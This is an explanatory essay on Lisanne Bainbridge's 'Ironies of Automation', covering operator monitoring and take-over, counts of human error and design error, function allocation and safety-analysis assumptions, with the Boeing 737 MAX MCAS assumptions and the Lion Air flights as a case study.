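# What designers expect of human operators in automated systems, and the ironies of automation

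## Bainbridge's 1983 argument and its background

The ironies of automation are ways in which automating a process can produce the opposite of what the people who automated it expected. The phrase comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on industrial process control, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that engineers often automate to avoid operators' mistakes, then rely on those same operators to monitor the automation and step in when it fails. Both duties are harder for someone who no longer runs the process.

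In this field, automation means giving a machine a task that a person used to do. *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide for plant designers, uses much the same definition. The operator is whoever runs the automated process, watches it or stands by to take over, such as a control-room worker, a pilot, a driver, or an official who reviews a computer's decisions. A designer is anyone whose choices determine what the machine does and what people do, including managers and writers of standards as well as engineers. Specialists call this division of tasks between machines and people function allocation. Human oversight means any arrangement in which a person's job is to watch, approve, correct or stop an automated system.

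### A batch plant before and after automation

A batch chemical plant makes its product one vessel-load at a time. According to the International Society of Automation (ISA), workers usually fill the reactor, adjust the conditions inside it while the reaction runs, then shut it down and empty it. The vessel can be quite simple. In the reactor of Simtronics' *Process Description*, motor-driven paddles stir the contents and hot or cold water circulates through a jacket around the outside wall. Many of these reactions give off heat, and heat speeds them up, so much of the skill lies in controlling the temperature.

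One British dye factory ran a process of this kind by hand for many years. The reactor held 600 US gallons (about 2.3 cubic metres), and workers fed nitrosyl sulfuric acid into it for about five hours and had to keep the temperature between 30 and 40 °C, according to *Can overcooling a reactor cause a runaway reaction?* (2021), a short safety note. An operator who does this job knows many things without looking them up, such as how far open the valve is and why, or how quickly the temperature fell the last time the cooling came on.

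But controlling the process by hand was not safe. The factory had made hundreds of batches without trouble when, in 1996, one overheated to almost 50 °C early in the feed. The staff stopped the feed, cooled the batch to 25 °C, which was too cold, and restarted the feed. Chemicals react slowly at low temperatures, so they can build up and then react all at once. By the end of the feed, the cooling could no longer hold the temperature, which rose past the top of the instrument's range, and the reactor exploded. An engineer who reads that account will probably want to automate the valves.

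In an automated version of the plant, a sensor sends the temperature to a controller, which compares it with a target and opens or closes the valves on the cooling-water and steam lines. *Automate Your Batch Process Part 2*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes this arrangement for a jacketed vessel. A program can run the other steps of the batch, from filling to draining. The operator moves to a control room and sees the temperature on a screen.

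The operator is left with two duties, monitoring and take-over. Monitoring means watching the automation to notice when it is not working correctly. Take-over means returning to direct control after the automation has failed or reached its limits. The operator has become the plant's fallback, the general term for whatever has to keep a system safe when the automation cannot. Wilkins and Tennant, in *Managing Infrequent Operational Procedures Is Critical to Safe Process Manufacturing*, note that operators in many facilities also still take manual control to start up a unit, change to another grade of product or adjust to a new raw material.

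Monitoring a batch process is harder than it sounds because the correct temperature may change as the batch proceeds. Bainbridge pointed out that the operator has to know how each variable should change over time, which takes special training or a special display.

Suppose the 1996 sequence happens in the automated plant. The batch gets too cold, the program keeps feeding, and some hours later the temperature is still rising even though the controller has fully opened the cooling valve. The person who hears the alarm may not have run a feed by hand for a year, and the trouble began several hours earlier, when nobody was controlling the batch by hand. A well-designed plant would automatically block feeding to a cold reactor, but only if its designer had thought of that failure.

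### How the paper came about

Bainbridge had been studying operators for about twenty years when she wrote "Ironies of Automation". From 1962 to 1964 she was a research assistant in Ted Crossman's group at Oxford, where one of her jobs was to follow a paper-mill operator and record everything he did and what information he had. She earned her doctorate in 1972 with research on process controllers, and she published studies of the people who manage the electricity supply to steel-making furnaces. That work convinced her that a person controlling a changing process keeps a running overview of it, built up from their own predictions and decisions, and that a newcomer cannot get this overview simply by looking at a display.

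*Ironies of Automation* began as an uninvited talk at a conference on man-machine systems in Baden-Baden, West Germany, in September 1982. *Automatica*, a control-engineering journal, received the manuscript that December and, after a revision in May 1983, printed it as a five-page "brief paper". Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and her own earlier ones rather than a new experiment, and added the occasional anecdote. In one, managers at an automated plant had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

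Accounts differ on where Bainbridge's ideas came from. Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, wrote a 2017 tribute that shares the paper's main title, *Ironies of Automation*, and names the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen as probably the greatest influence. Bainbridge has firmly rejected this, objecting that Rasmussen's models leave out how an operator builds up an overview of a changing situation. She says a central concern of her paper is the operator who takes over without having had time to build that overview. Her career fits her account better than Strauch's, since she was studying process operators before Rasmussen published on the subject.

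### Three Mile Island

Bainbridge's paper appeared four years after the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a combination of equipment failures and human errors there "wrecked the reactor core and frightened the country", as Hanauer (1982) put it in *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety*. Much of the blame fell on the people in the control room. Time's headline later that year, *Human error is to blame*, was typical, and even the power company's own film for visitors listed operator failures alongside broken equipment and ambiguous instruments.

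According to Strauch, findings of operator error led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing operators from such systems. Strauch counts Bainbridge among the researchers who explained why this would only make matters worse.

That call was not the main official response in the United States, though some people may well have made it. Hanauer, who worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission but was writing in a personal capacity, reviewed what regulators and industry had done since the accident. The programmes mostly concerned better training, clearer procedures and better control rooms. An inquiry ordered by the commission traced the operators' errors to things outside their control, including poor training and misleading instruments. The commission even added a shift technical advisor to the crew, who needed a college-level education in engineering or science. The advisor's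 main duty was to work out what was happening in an emergency, and the role included no routine operating duties that would interfere with this.

Function allocation got less attention. Equipment designers had decided which safety actions to automate and which to assign to the crew, and Hanauer thought it was still an open question whether they had chosen well. In the reactors of the time, automatic systems shut down the chain reaction and began cooling the core, while people controlled the later removal of heat. Ten years later, the IAEA guide's expert group found that design teams were still making many of these decisions ad hoc, and that studies after Three Mile Island had rarely examined the role designers had given operators.

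Bainbridge never mentions the accident, but it probably accounts for some of the "increased interest in human factors among engineers" she notes in her opening paragraphs. Because of it, control engineers who read her in 1983 had a recent and frightening case in mind.

### Irony, paradox and what designers expect

Bainbridge opens the paper by defining an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected", and a paradox as a "seemingly absurd though perhaps really well-founded statement". Her main irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. She later presents the paradox that by automating a process, designers give the operator a task that is possible only for someone who is already controlling it.

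Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, credit Bainbridge with a slightly different sense of "irony": a solution that increases a problem when it should reduce it. Her own definition depends on what somebody expected, so a plant's need for more operator training after automation is not an irony if its owners foresaw it and budgeted for it.

Bainbridge wrote that the important ironies of the usual approach to automation lie in the expectations of system designers and in the nature of the tasks left to operators. She said only that designers' view of the operator "may be" that this person is unreliable and inefficient and should be removed, and she offered no survey to show how many designers held that view.

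*Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), a NASA report that Bainbridge cites, provides some support. Wiener and Curry wrote that designers, faced with endless accident reports, are tempted to "automate human error out of the system", and they called this the traditional dream of engineers. Both knew the aviation industry well, but they were arguing against the view they described, and their account is an informed impression that isn't based on a count of designers.

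### The argument step by step

Bainbridge did not number her steps. Set out as premises, with the conclusion last, they run as follows.

1. Designers see operators as unreliable and inefficient, and would like to remove them from the system.
2. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. Whatever they cannot automate stays with the operator, who may end up with what Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks".
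3. What stays is mainly monitoring and take-over. The operator has to notice that the automation has gone wrong, and then either call someone more experienced or control the process directly.
4. These duties need skill, knowledge and current information. Steadying a process by hand takes practised skill, finding the fault takes an understanding of how the process behaves, and choosing what to do takes an up-to-date grasp of its present state.
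5. People acquire and keep all of these by controlling the process themselves. Automation takes that practice away and leaves the operator out of the loop, meaning without an up-to-date grasp of the process because the machine is in control.
6. Take-over usually comes when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual handling. The operator is therefore least prepared when the need is greatest.

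Most of Bainbridge's argument does not depend on the first premise, that designers have a low opinion of operators. Designers automate for other reasons too, and Wiener and Curry name economics as a goal alongside safety. They cite an analysis in which a 3% saving in jet fuel could raise a major US airline's profits by 23%. An engineer who installs an autopilot to save fuel may think very highly of pilots, but the pilots will still lose practice, and everything from the second premise onward still applies. Without the first premise, the argument loses only the irony of a designer who set out to remove human weakness from the system and ended up depending on it more.

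The leftover tasks, by contrast, are essential to the argument. If a designer could also automate the response to every failure, nobody would need to take over, and the operator's lack of practice would do no harm. Bainbridge recommended automating the response where shutting down is simple and cheap. She gave an aircraft in flight as her example of a system that a person or machine must keep stable instead.

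### Complacency, automation bias and deskilling

Writers sometimes confuse the irony with three related, better-known concepts. Complacency is checking automation less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is acting on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Deskilling is the loss of skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. Strauch lists all three as separate lines of research that Bainbridge's paper influenced.

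Complacency, deskilling and losing track of the process are things that may happen to an operator, whereas an irony is a mismatch between what somebody expected of automation and what it brought about. Any of the three can contribute to that mismatch, but none is necessary for it. The control-room worker in the automated dye plant might check every reading, distrust the computer and have excellent manual skills, yet still need several minutes to work out why the batch is heating up. That operator is neither complacent nor deskilled but has lost track of the process, and the take-over may fail for that reason alone. Deskilling can also occur without irony, as when a factory owner automates in order to hire cheaper, less skilled workers and gets the result they expected.

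Strauch reports that 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's paper by November 2016, compared with 564 for Wiener and Curry's. By 2023, Google Scholar listed more than 2,800 citations of Bainbridge's paper. Researchers have applied the argument beyond process plants and cockpits, to financial trading, cloud computing, self-driving cars and AI.

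## The expectation that removing the operator removes human error

The usual argument for automating human error away is that people cause most accidents and machines do not make human mistakes, so a system with fewer people in it will have fewer accidents. Bainbridge replied that designers make errors too, and that operators are still left with the tasks that are not automated. Neither reply addresses the claim that people cause most accidents, which is usually stated with a number.

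### Counting human error

The NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) notes that analyses of accident data implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents. It adds that people have used this figure to justify plans for a safer aviation system in which human operators have a much smaller role, or none. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) cites statistics in which the flight crew was a causal factor in over 60% of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft.

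Accidents tend to have several causes, so neither figure means that removing pilots would prevent 60% or 80% of accidents. If a sensor fails, a display misleads the crew and a pilot then moves the wrong lever, the accident counts towards human error, but an analyst could just as fairly count it towards equipment failure or bad design. Shares calculated this way can add up to far more than 100%.

Operators' errors also depend a good deal on the situation that other people have put them in. In a Flight Safety Foundation article about a NASA study of recent airline accidents, researchers judged that almost all experienced pilots would be vulnerable to similar errors if they worked in the same environment and knew only what the accident crew knew at each moment. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, tells companies that the likelihood of human failure depends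 on factors such as interface design, time pressure and workload. If another pilot would probably have made the same mistake, redesigning the display is an alternative to replacing the pilot with a machine.

A bigger problem is that nobody counts the accidents operators prevent. A pilot who copes with a faulty instrument and lands on time prompts no investigation. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the industry collects large volumes of data on failures and errors but lacks data on the behaviour that produces routine success, so managers and designers base decisions on a small and unrepresentative sample. In the NASA slides *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook added that the data people have affect how they think about problems and solutions.

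*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from the North American airline pilots' union ALPA, attempts a rough correction. It uses Line Operations Safety Audits, in which observers ride in the cockpit on normal flights. According to these audits, pilots step in to manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of such flights. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jets made about 629,000 successful flights for every accident. At the audits' rate, pilots would have intervened on roughly 126,000 of them. If human error contributes to 80% of accidents, there were about 157,000 interventions for every accident involving human error, which is the figure ALPA gives.

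ALPA concludes that "pilots cause safety every day", but the arithmetic doesn't support a claim that strong. Some malfunctions are trivial, and nobody knows how many of those flights would have crashed if the crew had done nothing, or if a machine had dealt with the fault. The number makes more sense as a break-even point. An airline that replaced its pilots with a machine that made none of their errors would still have more accidents if the machine let more than about one in 157,000 of those malfunctions lead to a crash. How demanding that standard is depends on how many of the malfunctions need judgement and how many are trivial, such as blown light bulbs, and the 20% figure doesn't separate them.

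Simulator studies can get closer to an answer. Etherington and colleagues used a Boeing 737-800 simulator to study crews in routine flight and during system failures, and varied the make-up of the crew to measure what the pilots contributed. But the study compared crew arrangements with each other, so it can't show how an aircraft built to fly without pilots would perform.

The psychologist Erik Hollnagel has made the study of what goes right into a general approach called Safety-II. Leveson (2020) rejects it in *Safety III*, arguing that Hollnagel's case contains flaws and inaccuracies, and contrasts it with an account of how engineers in different industries actually practise safety. The point about missing recoveries does not depend on Safety-II, because it requires only a gap in the accident statistics.

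### Designers' errors

The people who design automated systems also make mistakes. Bainbridge wrote that designer errors "can be a major source of operating problems", but gave no figures. She explained that people who had collected data were reluctant to publish it because the numbers were hard to interpret. People report some types of error more readily than others, and they may disagree about where an error began.

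Kidam and Hurme (2012) describe some less scholarly reasons in *Design as a contributor to chemical process accidents*. In the 1970s many designers refused to accept the term "design error", and one common attitude was that other companies might make such errors but their own would not. By 2012 design reviews were common, but many firms still did not like to discuss their errors, for legal and personal reasons and to protect the company's image.

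The sample closest to Bainbridge's subject comes from HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet on why control systems fail. A control system is the part of the plant that takes over the operator's work, so its failures are a fair test of the idea that machines bring fewer errors. HSE analysed 34 incidents and gave each a primary cause, and FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a summary for facilities managers, lists the results:

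- inadequate specification, 44%
- changes after commissioning, 20%
- design and implementation, 15%
- operation and maintenance, 15%
- installation and commissioning, 6%

About three-fifths of the failures were therefore already in the system before anyone operated it. A specification defines what a system has to do, and it is easy to make errors in it that good engineering afterwards cannot fix. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, gives an example. A plant's firefighting water supply had an alarm that sounded if the pressure fell, so that staff could arrange another supply. Someone shut off the water by mistake, but water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up and the alarm stayed silent. The alarm worked as specified, but its designers had specified a device that measured pressure when they wanted to know whether water was available.

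HSE's percentages come from a small sample, in which 44% is 15 of 34 incidents, and HSE chose the cases to raise awareness of defects that companies could have prevented. The analysis dates from the booklet's first edition in 1995, although HSE still considered the findings valid in 2003. The sample includes only control-system failures, so it leaves out accidents in which the control system worked and the operator made the mistake. The low share for operation and maintenance therefore can't be compared with aviation's 80%.

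Kidam and Hurme had a larger sample, 284 accidents involving the main equipment of process plants, such as pipes, reactors and storage tanks. They found at least one design error in 224 of them, or 79%, and an average of 2.35 errors in each of those cases. They used a generous definition from a 1975 study, which counts a design error whenever somebody changes the design or the operating procedures after the incident, though they excluded changes that dealt with human or organisational failings. The 79% is therefore, in effect, the share of accidents in which investigators found something in the design worth changing. Design made up only about a quarter of all the contributing causes.

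Only about 3% of these errors concerned automation and instrumentation. Poor layout was the most common type, at 17%, followed by mistakes about how chemicals react and about process conditions. The study is therefore good evidence that engineers make consequential mistakes, but weak evidence about the mistakes they make when they replace an operator with automation.

Estimates of the share of accidents caused by design have also risen over time. Kidam and Hurme cite a 1984 review that attributed 25% of accidents on average to design, while the later studies they list put the figure at 50–60%. For infrastructure, aviation, railways and nuclear power, they give a range of about 50–90%, citing several papers, including Kinnersley and Roelen (2007). The rise is probably due to researchers becoming readier to look for a design error behind other causes, rather than to designers becoming more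 careless. For example, some companies used to record "bad weather" as the root cause of an accident, but Kidam and Hurme would ask why the designer had not allowed for the worst weather. Bainbridge was right to worry about how to interpret such figures, and the same worry applies to counts of operator error.

Automation therefore moves some of the opportunities for error from operators to designers. This can be an improvement, because a programmer who finds a missing step can add it permanently, while a worker who forgets a step may forget it again. Until someone finds the omission, though, the program will repeat it in every batch at every plant that uses the program.

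### Who gets which task

Bainbridge's other reply was about the tasks left to the operator, which a designer who automates everything possible never really chooses. The approach of automating everything possible is still recognisable in modern guidance. *Function allocation myths, process and emerging methods*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory, says that the process starts by asking whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety reasons, and whether it is achievable. Engineers need to divide up the tasks only if the answer to either question is no.

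The best-known alternative is to compare people with machines and give each task to whichever does it better. It goes back to *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report by ten psychologists for the US Air Navigation Development Board. The report's eleven-statement comparison became known as the Fitts list, after its editor, Paul Fitts. People appeared better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts for a long time and recalling what is relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines appeared better at responding quickly and with great force, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once.

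Fitts and colleagues were more cautious than the list's later reputation suggests. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. They also considered four possible roles for air-traffic controllers, ranging from no role to doing most of the critical tasks with better equipment. They were particularly doubtful about fully automatic control with a human monitor, and concluded that, as a rule, machines should monitor people.

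A task list for the dye reactor described earlier shows what happens when a designer goes through the work line by line. The "after" column is a guess at a fairly typical installation.

| Task in one batch | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the reactor and run the feed | Operator | Program |
| Hold the temperature between 30 and 40 °C | Operator, by adjusting the cooling | Controller |
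| Drain the reactor | Operator | Program |
| Notice that the batch is behaving oddly | Operator, while adjusting the cooling | Operator, from a screen or an alarm |
| Decide whether to stop or restart the feed | Operator | Program in the cases its designer foresaw, operator in the rest |
| Work out whether a strange reading is real | Operator | Operator, who now has to suspect the controller too |
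| Check that the program is on the right step | No such task | Operator |
| Take over from a failed controller | No such task | Operator |

The operator has lost the three jobs that filled most of the shift and gained two new ones. Each line looks sensible by the standard of the Fitts list. Holding a temperature is repetitive and calls for quick responses, so a machine should do it, while deciding what to do about an odd batch takes judgement and should stay with a person. But the jobs depend on one another. Adjusting the cooling by hand was how the worker noticed odd behaviour, such as a batch that was still warming up even though the valve was further open than the day before. After automation, the operator is still expected to notice such problems but no longer makes the adjustments that revealed them.

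Dekker and Woods (2002) made this a general objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that dividing up tasks by comparing strengths treats a machine as a simple substitute for a person, when automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They think designers should stop asking who does what and instead ask "How do we make them get along together?" Bainbridge had made a milder version of the point nineteen years earlier, calling the Fitts list approach "no longer sufficient" because it did not consider how people and computers would work together, or how to maintain the operator's skills and motivation.

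According to de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, Fitts himself called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. He had also reasoned that once psychologists understand exactly how a person performs a function, engineers should be able to build a machine that performs it as well or better, so a failure to build one only shows that the understanding is incomplete. On that reasoning, the human side of the list contains the functions engineers can't yet specify, and it shrinks as they learn more. Inductive reasoning was on the human side in 1951, but by 2011 de Winter and Dodou could point to machine learning. A designer who follows the list through several generations of equipment will end up automating everything possible and leaving the rest to the operator.

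De Winter and Dodou still defend the list. They treat it as a scientific theory that describes which functions people automate, and they think it does this well, since machines have mostly taken over the routine work in aviation and elsewhere. They note that its critics do not tell engineers whether to automate a given function. They also cite Lintern, who replied to Dekker and colleagues that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously give up on allocating functions.

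Someone has to decide whether a controller or a person will move the cooling valve, and "make them get along" doesn't settle it. But Dekker and Woods are right about what the decision leaves out. A designer could address much of their criticism by writing out the right-hand column of the table before building anything and asking, for each job left to the operator, whether someone who no longer does the jobs above it could still do it.

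### What designers believe

There is still little direct evidence of what designers think of operators. Researchers have tended to infer designers' beliefs from accidents rather than ask the designers. In *In what ways are designers' and operators' reasonable-world assumptions not reasonable assumptions?*, Busby and Chung (2003) searched a set of accident reports for unstated assumptions made by designers, operators and maintenance staff that turned out to be false.

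In *How Distribution in Human Problem Solving Imperils Systems* (2003), Busby, Hughes and colleagues applied a similar method to 59 offshore incidents and four major offshore accidents. Operators and maintenance workers made most of the assumptions in the published examples. During one crane operation, for instance, the radio channel had failed and the operator did not hear three "stop" messages. The implied assumption was that silence meant nobody had anything to say.

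Busby and colleagues drew advice for designers from these cases. For example, designers should expect operators to be unpractised with emergency controls, and should not assume that people's roles allow them to perform the functions delegated to them. Busby and colleagues considered most of the advice obvious, but thought some of the incidents showed that designers were not applying it systematically. They acknowledged the limits of incident reports as data, and the method can't establish what any particular designer had in mind.

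If designers do neglect this advice, they expect too much of operators, which is nearly the opposite of thinking them unreliable. Some older engineering models have the same flaw. Strauch quotes one, of a fighter pilot returning to an aircraft carrier, based on the assumption that "the operator remembers and executes the correct sequence of subtasks". A designer may well distrust people in routine work but count on them in an emergency, and never have to compare the two views because they come up at different stages of a project.

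Alternatively, designers may not think about operators very much. In 1997, the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley used the word "abuse" for automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. An engineer can do this without having any opinion of operators.

Designers also have good reasons to automate. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), engineering psychologists divide up a system's functions by predicting, from tested theory or from experiments with simulated systems, whether automation or people will perform each one more reliably and economically. Often a machine is clearly better. Fitts and colleagues cited a 1947 experiment in which pilots became disoriented while blindfolded in flight, then had to level the aircraft using their instruments. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls, and an automatic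 pilot would have reacted much faster. Machines also make fewer errors in routine tasks and do not get bored.

Some automation prevents human error by making a known mistake impossible. Fitts and colleagues observed that the railways had long relied on people to keep traffic moving and mainly on automatic equipment to prevent collisions. They wanted something similar for aviation, so that nobody in the air or on the ground could assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Bainbridge also included simple hardware interlocks among the ways a machine can counteract human error. An interlock that shuts off the feed whenever the dye reactor is too cold would work on every shift, however tired or inexperienced the crew. The operator would have one more device to check but little other extra work, and would still get all the practice of running the batch.

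## How assumed operator responses enter safety analyses

An alarm on a cold dye reactor, unlike an interlock, works only if the operator responds by shutting off the feed. An engineer who relies on the alarm has to estimate how often the operator will do so and, in a formal safety analysis, write the estimate down. These analyses therefore record what designers expected of operators in a particular failure.

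### The basic formula

Suppose an accident happens only if the automation fails and the operator then fails to recover. In that case:

accident rate = rate of automation failure × probability that the operator fails to recover

In layer of protection analysis, a common method in chemical plants, process engineers estimate how often a fault will occur and multiply that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails. For an operator answering an alarm, they commonly use a failure probability of 0.1.

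Suppose the dye reactor's temperature controller fails dangerously once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. If the analysis makes the usual assumption that the operator fails to step in one time in ten, the reactor should overheat 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, or once a century. If the operator actually fails half the time, it will overheat once every twenty years, five times as often as the plant's owners expect. They may run the plant for a decade before a controller failure gives them reason to doubt their estimate.

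The 0.1 failure probability is a convention for fairly favourable conditions. Analysts are supposed to claim it only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment that failed and the operator has a clear instruction and enough time to follow it. If one sensor feeds both the controller and the alarm, for example, a wrong reading can make the batch overheat and keep the alarm silent. An operator without a warning will fail far more often than one time in ten, so 0.1 is the wrong probability for that fault.

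The formula can also quantify Bainbridge's argument. If a better controller fails once a century and nothing else changes, the reactor should overheat once in a thousand years. But an operator who meets the fault so rarely may be less ready for it. If the probability of failing to recover rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the reactor should overheat once in 200 years, so making the controller ten times as reliable only halves the rate of overheating.

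Something similar may have happened with aircraft engines. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) describes a 1998 study by American and European aerospace industry associations. Engines had become much more reliable over the previous twenty years, yet accidents in which the crew responded inappropriately to an engine malfunction were as frequent per departure as before. If malfunctions became rarer and these accidents did not, crews must have become more likely to mishandle each malfunction. The study attributed this partly to pilots no longer starting their careers as flight engineers, who used to become experts on engine trouble.

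### Written assumptions in nuclear plants and cars

Nuclear designers avoid some of this uncertainty by assuming no help from the operator for a set time after a fault. The grace period is the time a plant stays safe after a fault without human action. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety glossary gives typical values from twenty minutes to several days, and a common rule is thirty minutes for actions in the control room. In effect, designers set the operator's probability of failure to 1 for the first half hour, so the automatic systems must keep the plant safe on their own. The crew can use this time to work out what has happened, and designers rely on their actions afterwards.

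SAE International's standard J3016 sorts driving automation in cars into levels from 0 to 5, and its definition of Level 3 includes an assumption about the driver. At this level the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person in the driver's seat becomes a "fallback-ready user". This person need not watch the road but must be receptive to a request to take over, or to an obvious fault in the vehicle, and is expected to respond appropriately. A car that can reach a safe state without that person belongs at Level 4. J3016 is a classification, so it contains no test of whether real drivers meet the expectation.

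UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping systems, adds a minimum time for the driver to respond and a second fallback if the driver does not. When the system approaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", typically by slowing to a stop. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand begins, but it can start at once after a severe failure. The car also has to keep checking that the driver is available, from signs such as eye movements or use of the controls. Whether ten seconds is enough is a question for experiments on drivers' take-over times, but the regulation does not rely entirely on the answer. If the driver is asleep, the car stops on the motorway, which is dangerous but much safer than continuing with nobody in control.

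Aircraft designers allow pilots much less time. In a flight-test guide cited by Chandra and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts an assumed delay of three seconds between a pilot's recognition of an autopilot malfunction and the corrective action during climb, cruise and descent. It considers one second appropriate for phases in which the crew should be watching closely, such as the approach.

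### What MCAS did

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, is an unusually well-documented case of a wrong assumption about how operators would respond. Its engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to improve the handling.

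After two MAX aircraft crashed, the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, examined the design. According to its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. If the measured angle was still high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

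The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly, even if the aircraft was flying normally.

### Four assumptions and a rating

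As part of getting an airliner approved, Boeing carries out a hazard assessment, in which it lists possible failures and rates how severe their effects would be. The classes are minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and a higher rating obliges the designers to add more protection. Boeing told the NTSB that its assessment of MCAS rested on several assumptions, including these four:

1. Pilots will readily recognise a movement they did not command, and can counteract it by moving the flight controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
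2. Countering the failure will not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot will act immediately to reduce the extra force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
4. The crew will follow the memory procedures they have learned in training.

The relevant memory procedure was for a runaway stabiliser. The pilots hold the control column firmly, disengage the autopilot, use two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, and then trim the aircraft by hand.

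Boeing made the same assumptions about pilot responses for the flight controls of all its models, and these assumptions matched the FAA's rules. Under the flight-test guide of the time, "it is assumed that the pilot will take immediate action" to reduce control forces.

Boeing then tested how pilots responded to the failure in an engineering simulator. The engineers made the stabiliser move as fast and for as long as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose going down, and could feel the column getting heavier. The engineers did not simulate a cause, because they wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement whatever had produced it. A faulty sensor would also have set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the left and right instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. Neither the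 test nor the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included these warnings.

Boeing's expectation about how pilots would behave helped determine how many sensors MCAS used. Because of that expectation, Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it should be rare and might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. According to the House Committee, this rating was not severe enough to require redundant features such as a second sensor.

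Boeing had some evidence that the expectation was optimistic. The House Committee found a November 2012 email about simulator tests of a runaway stabiliser. One test pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and found the outcome "catastrophic". The engineer who wrote the email asked whether Boeing should raise the rating in case "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". The result appeared again in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA. The MAX's former chief project engineer told the committee that he learned of the result only while preparing for his interview in 2020.

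The pilots in that test were flying a wind-up turn, a progressively tightening manoeuvre that airline passengers should never experience. The test therefore didn't directly contradict the "major" rating, which applied to normal flight, but it showed that a few seconds' delay could turn a manageable failure into a fatal one.

In December 2015, an engineer also asked whether a single faulty sensor could affect MCAS. After other engineers raised the issue of faulty readings again, participants in a June 2016 meeting decided that no redesign was necessary. According to the minutes, this was because other systems, such as the stick shaker, would be reacting to the fault and MCAS was "small in comparison". The participants had therefore considered at least one of the alerts missing from the simulator test, but apparently saw it as a reason to worry less.

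Boeing also judged that repeated activations would be no worse than one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, attributes this judgment to the assumption that pilots would fully re-trim the aircraft after each activation.

### The three flights

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off in Indonesia with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted and continued for the whole flight, and the captain's instruments showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and had to do so several more times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain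 set the cutout switches, returned them to normal, saw the problem come back almost immediately and set them again. The crew went through three checklists and trimmed by hand until they landed.

On 29 October the same aircraft left Jakarta with a different crew and the same difference between the sensors. The first officer asked air traffic control what altitude and speed the radar showed. The pilots countered the first nose-down movements with the trim switches, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, during which MCAS could not operate. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement, but they only partly countered the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move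 if a pilot did nothing after two activations.

In November the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a faulty sensor and required pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them set for the rest of the flight.

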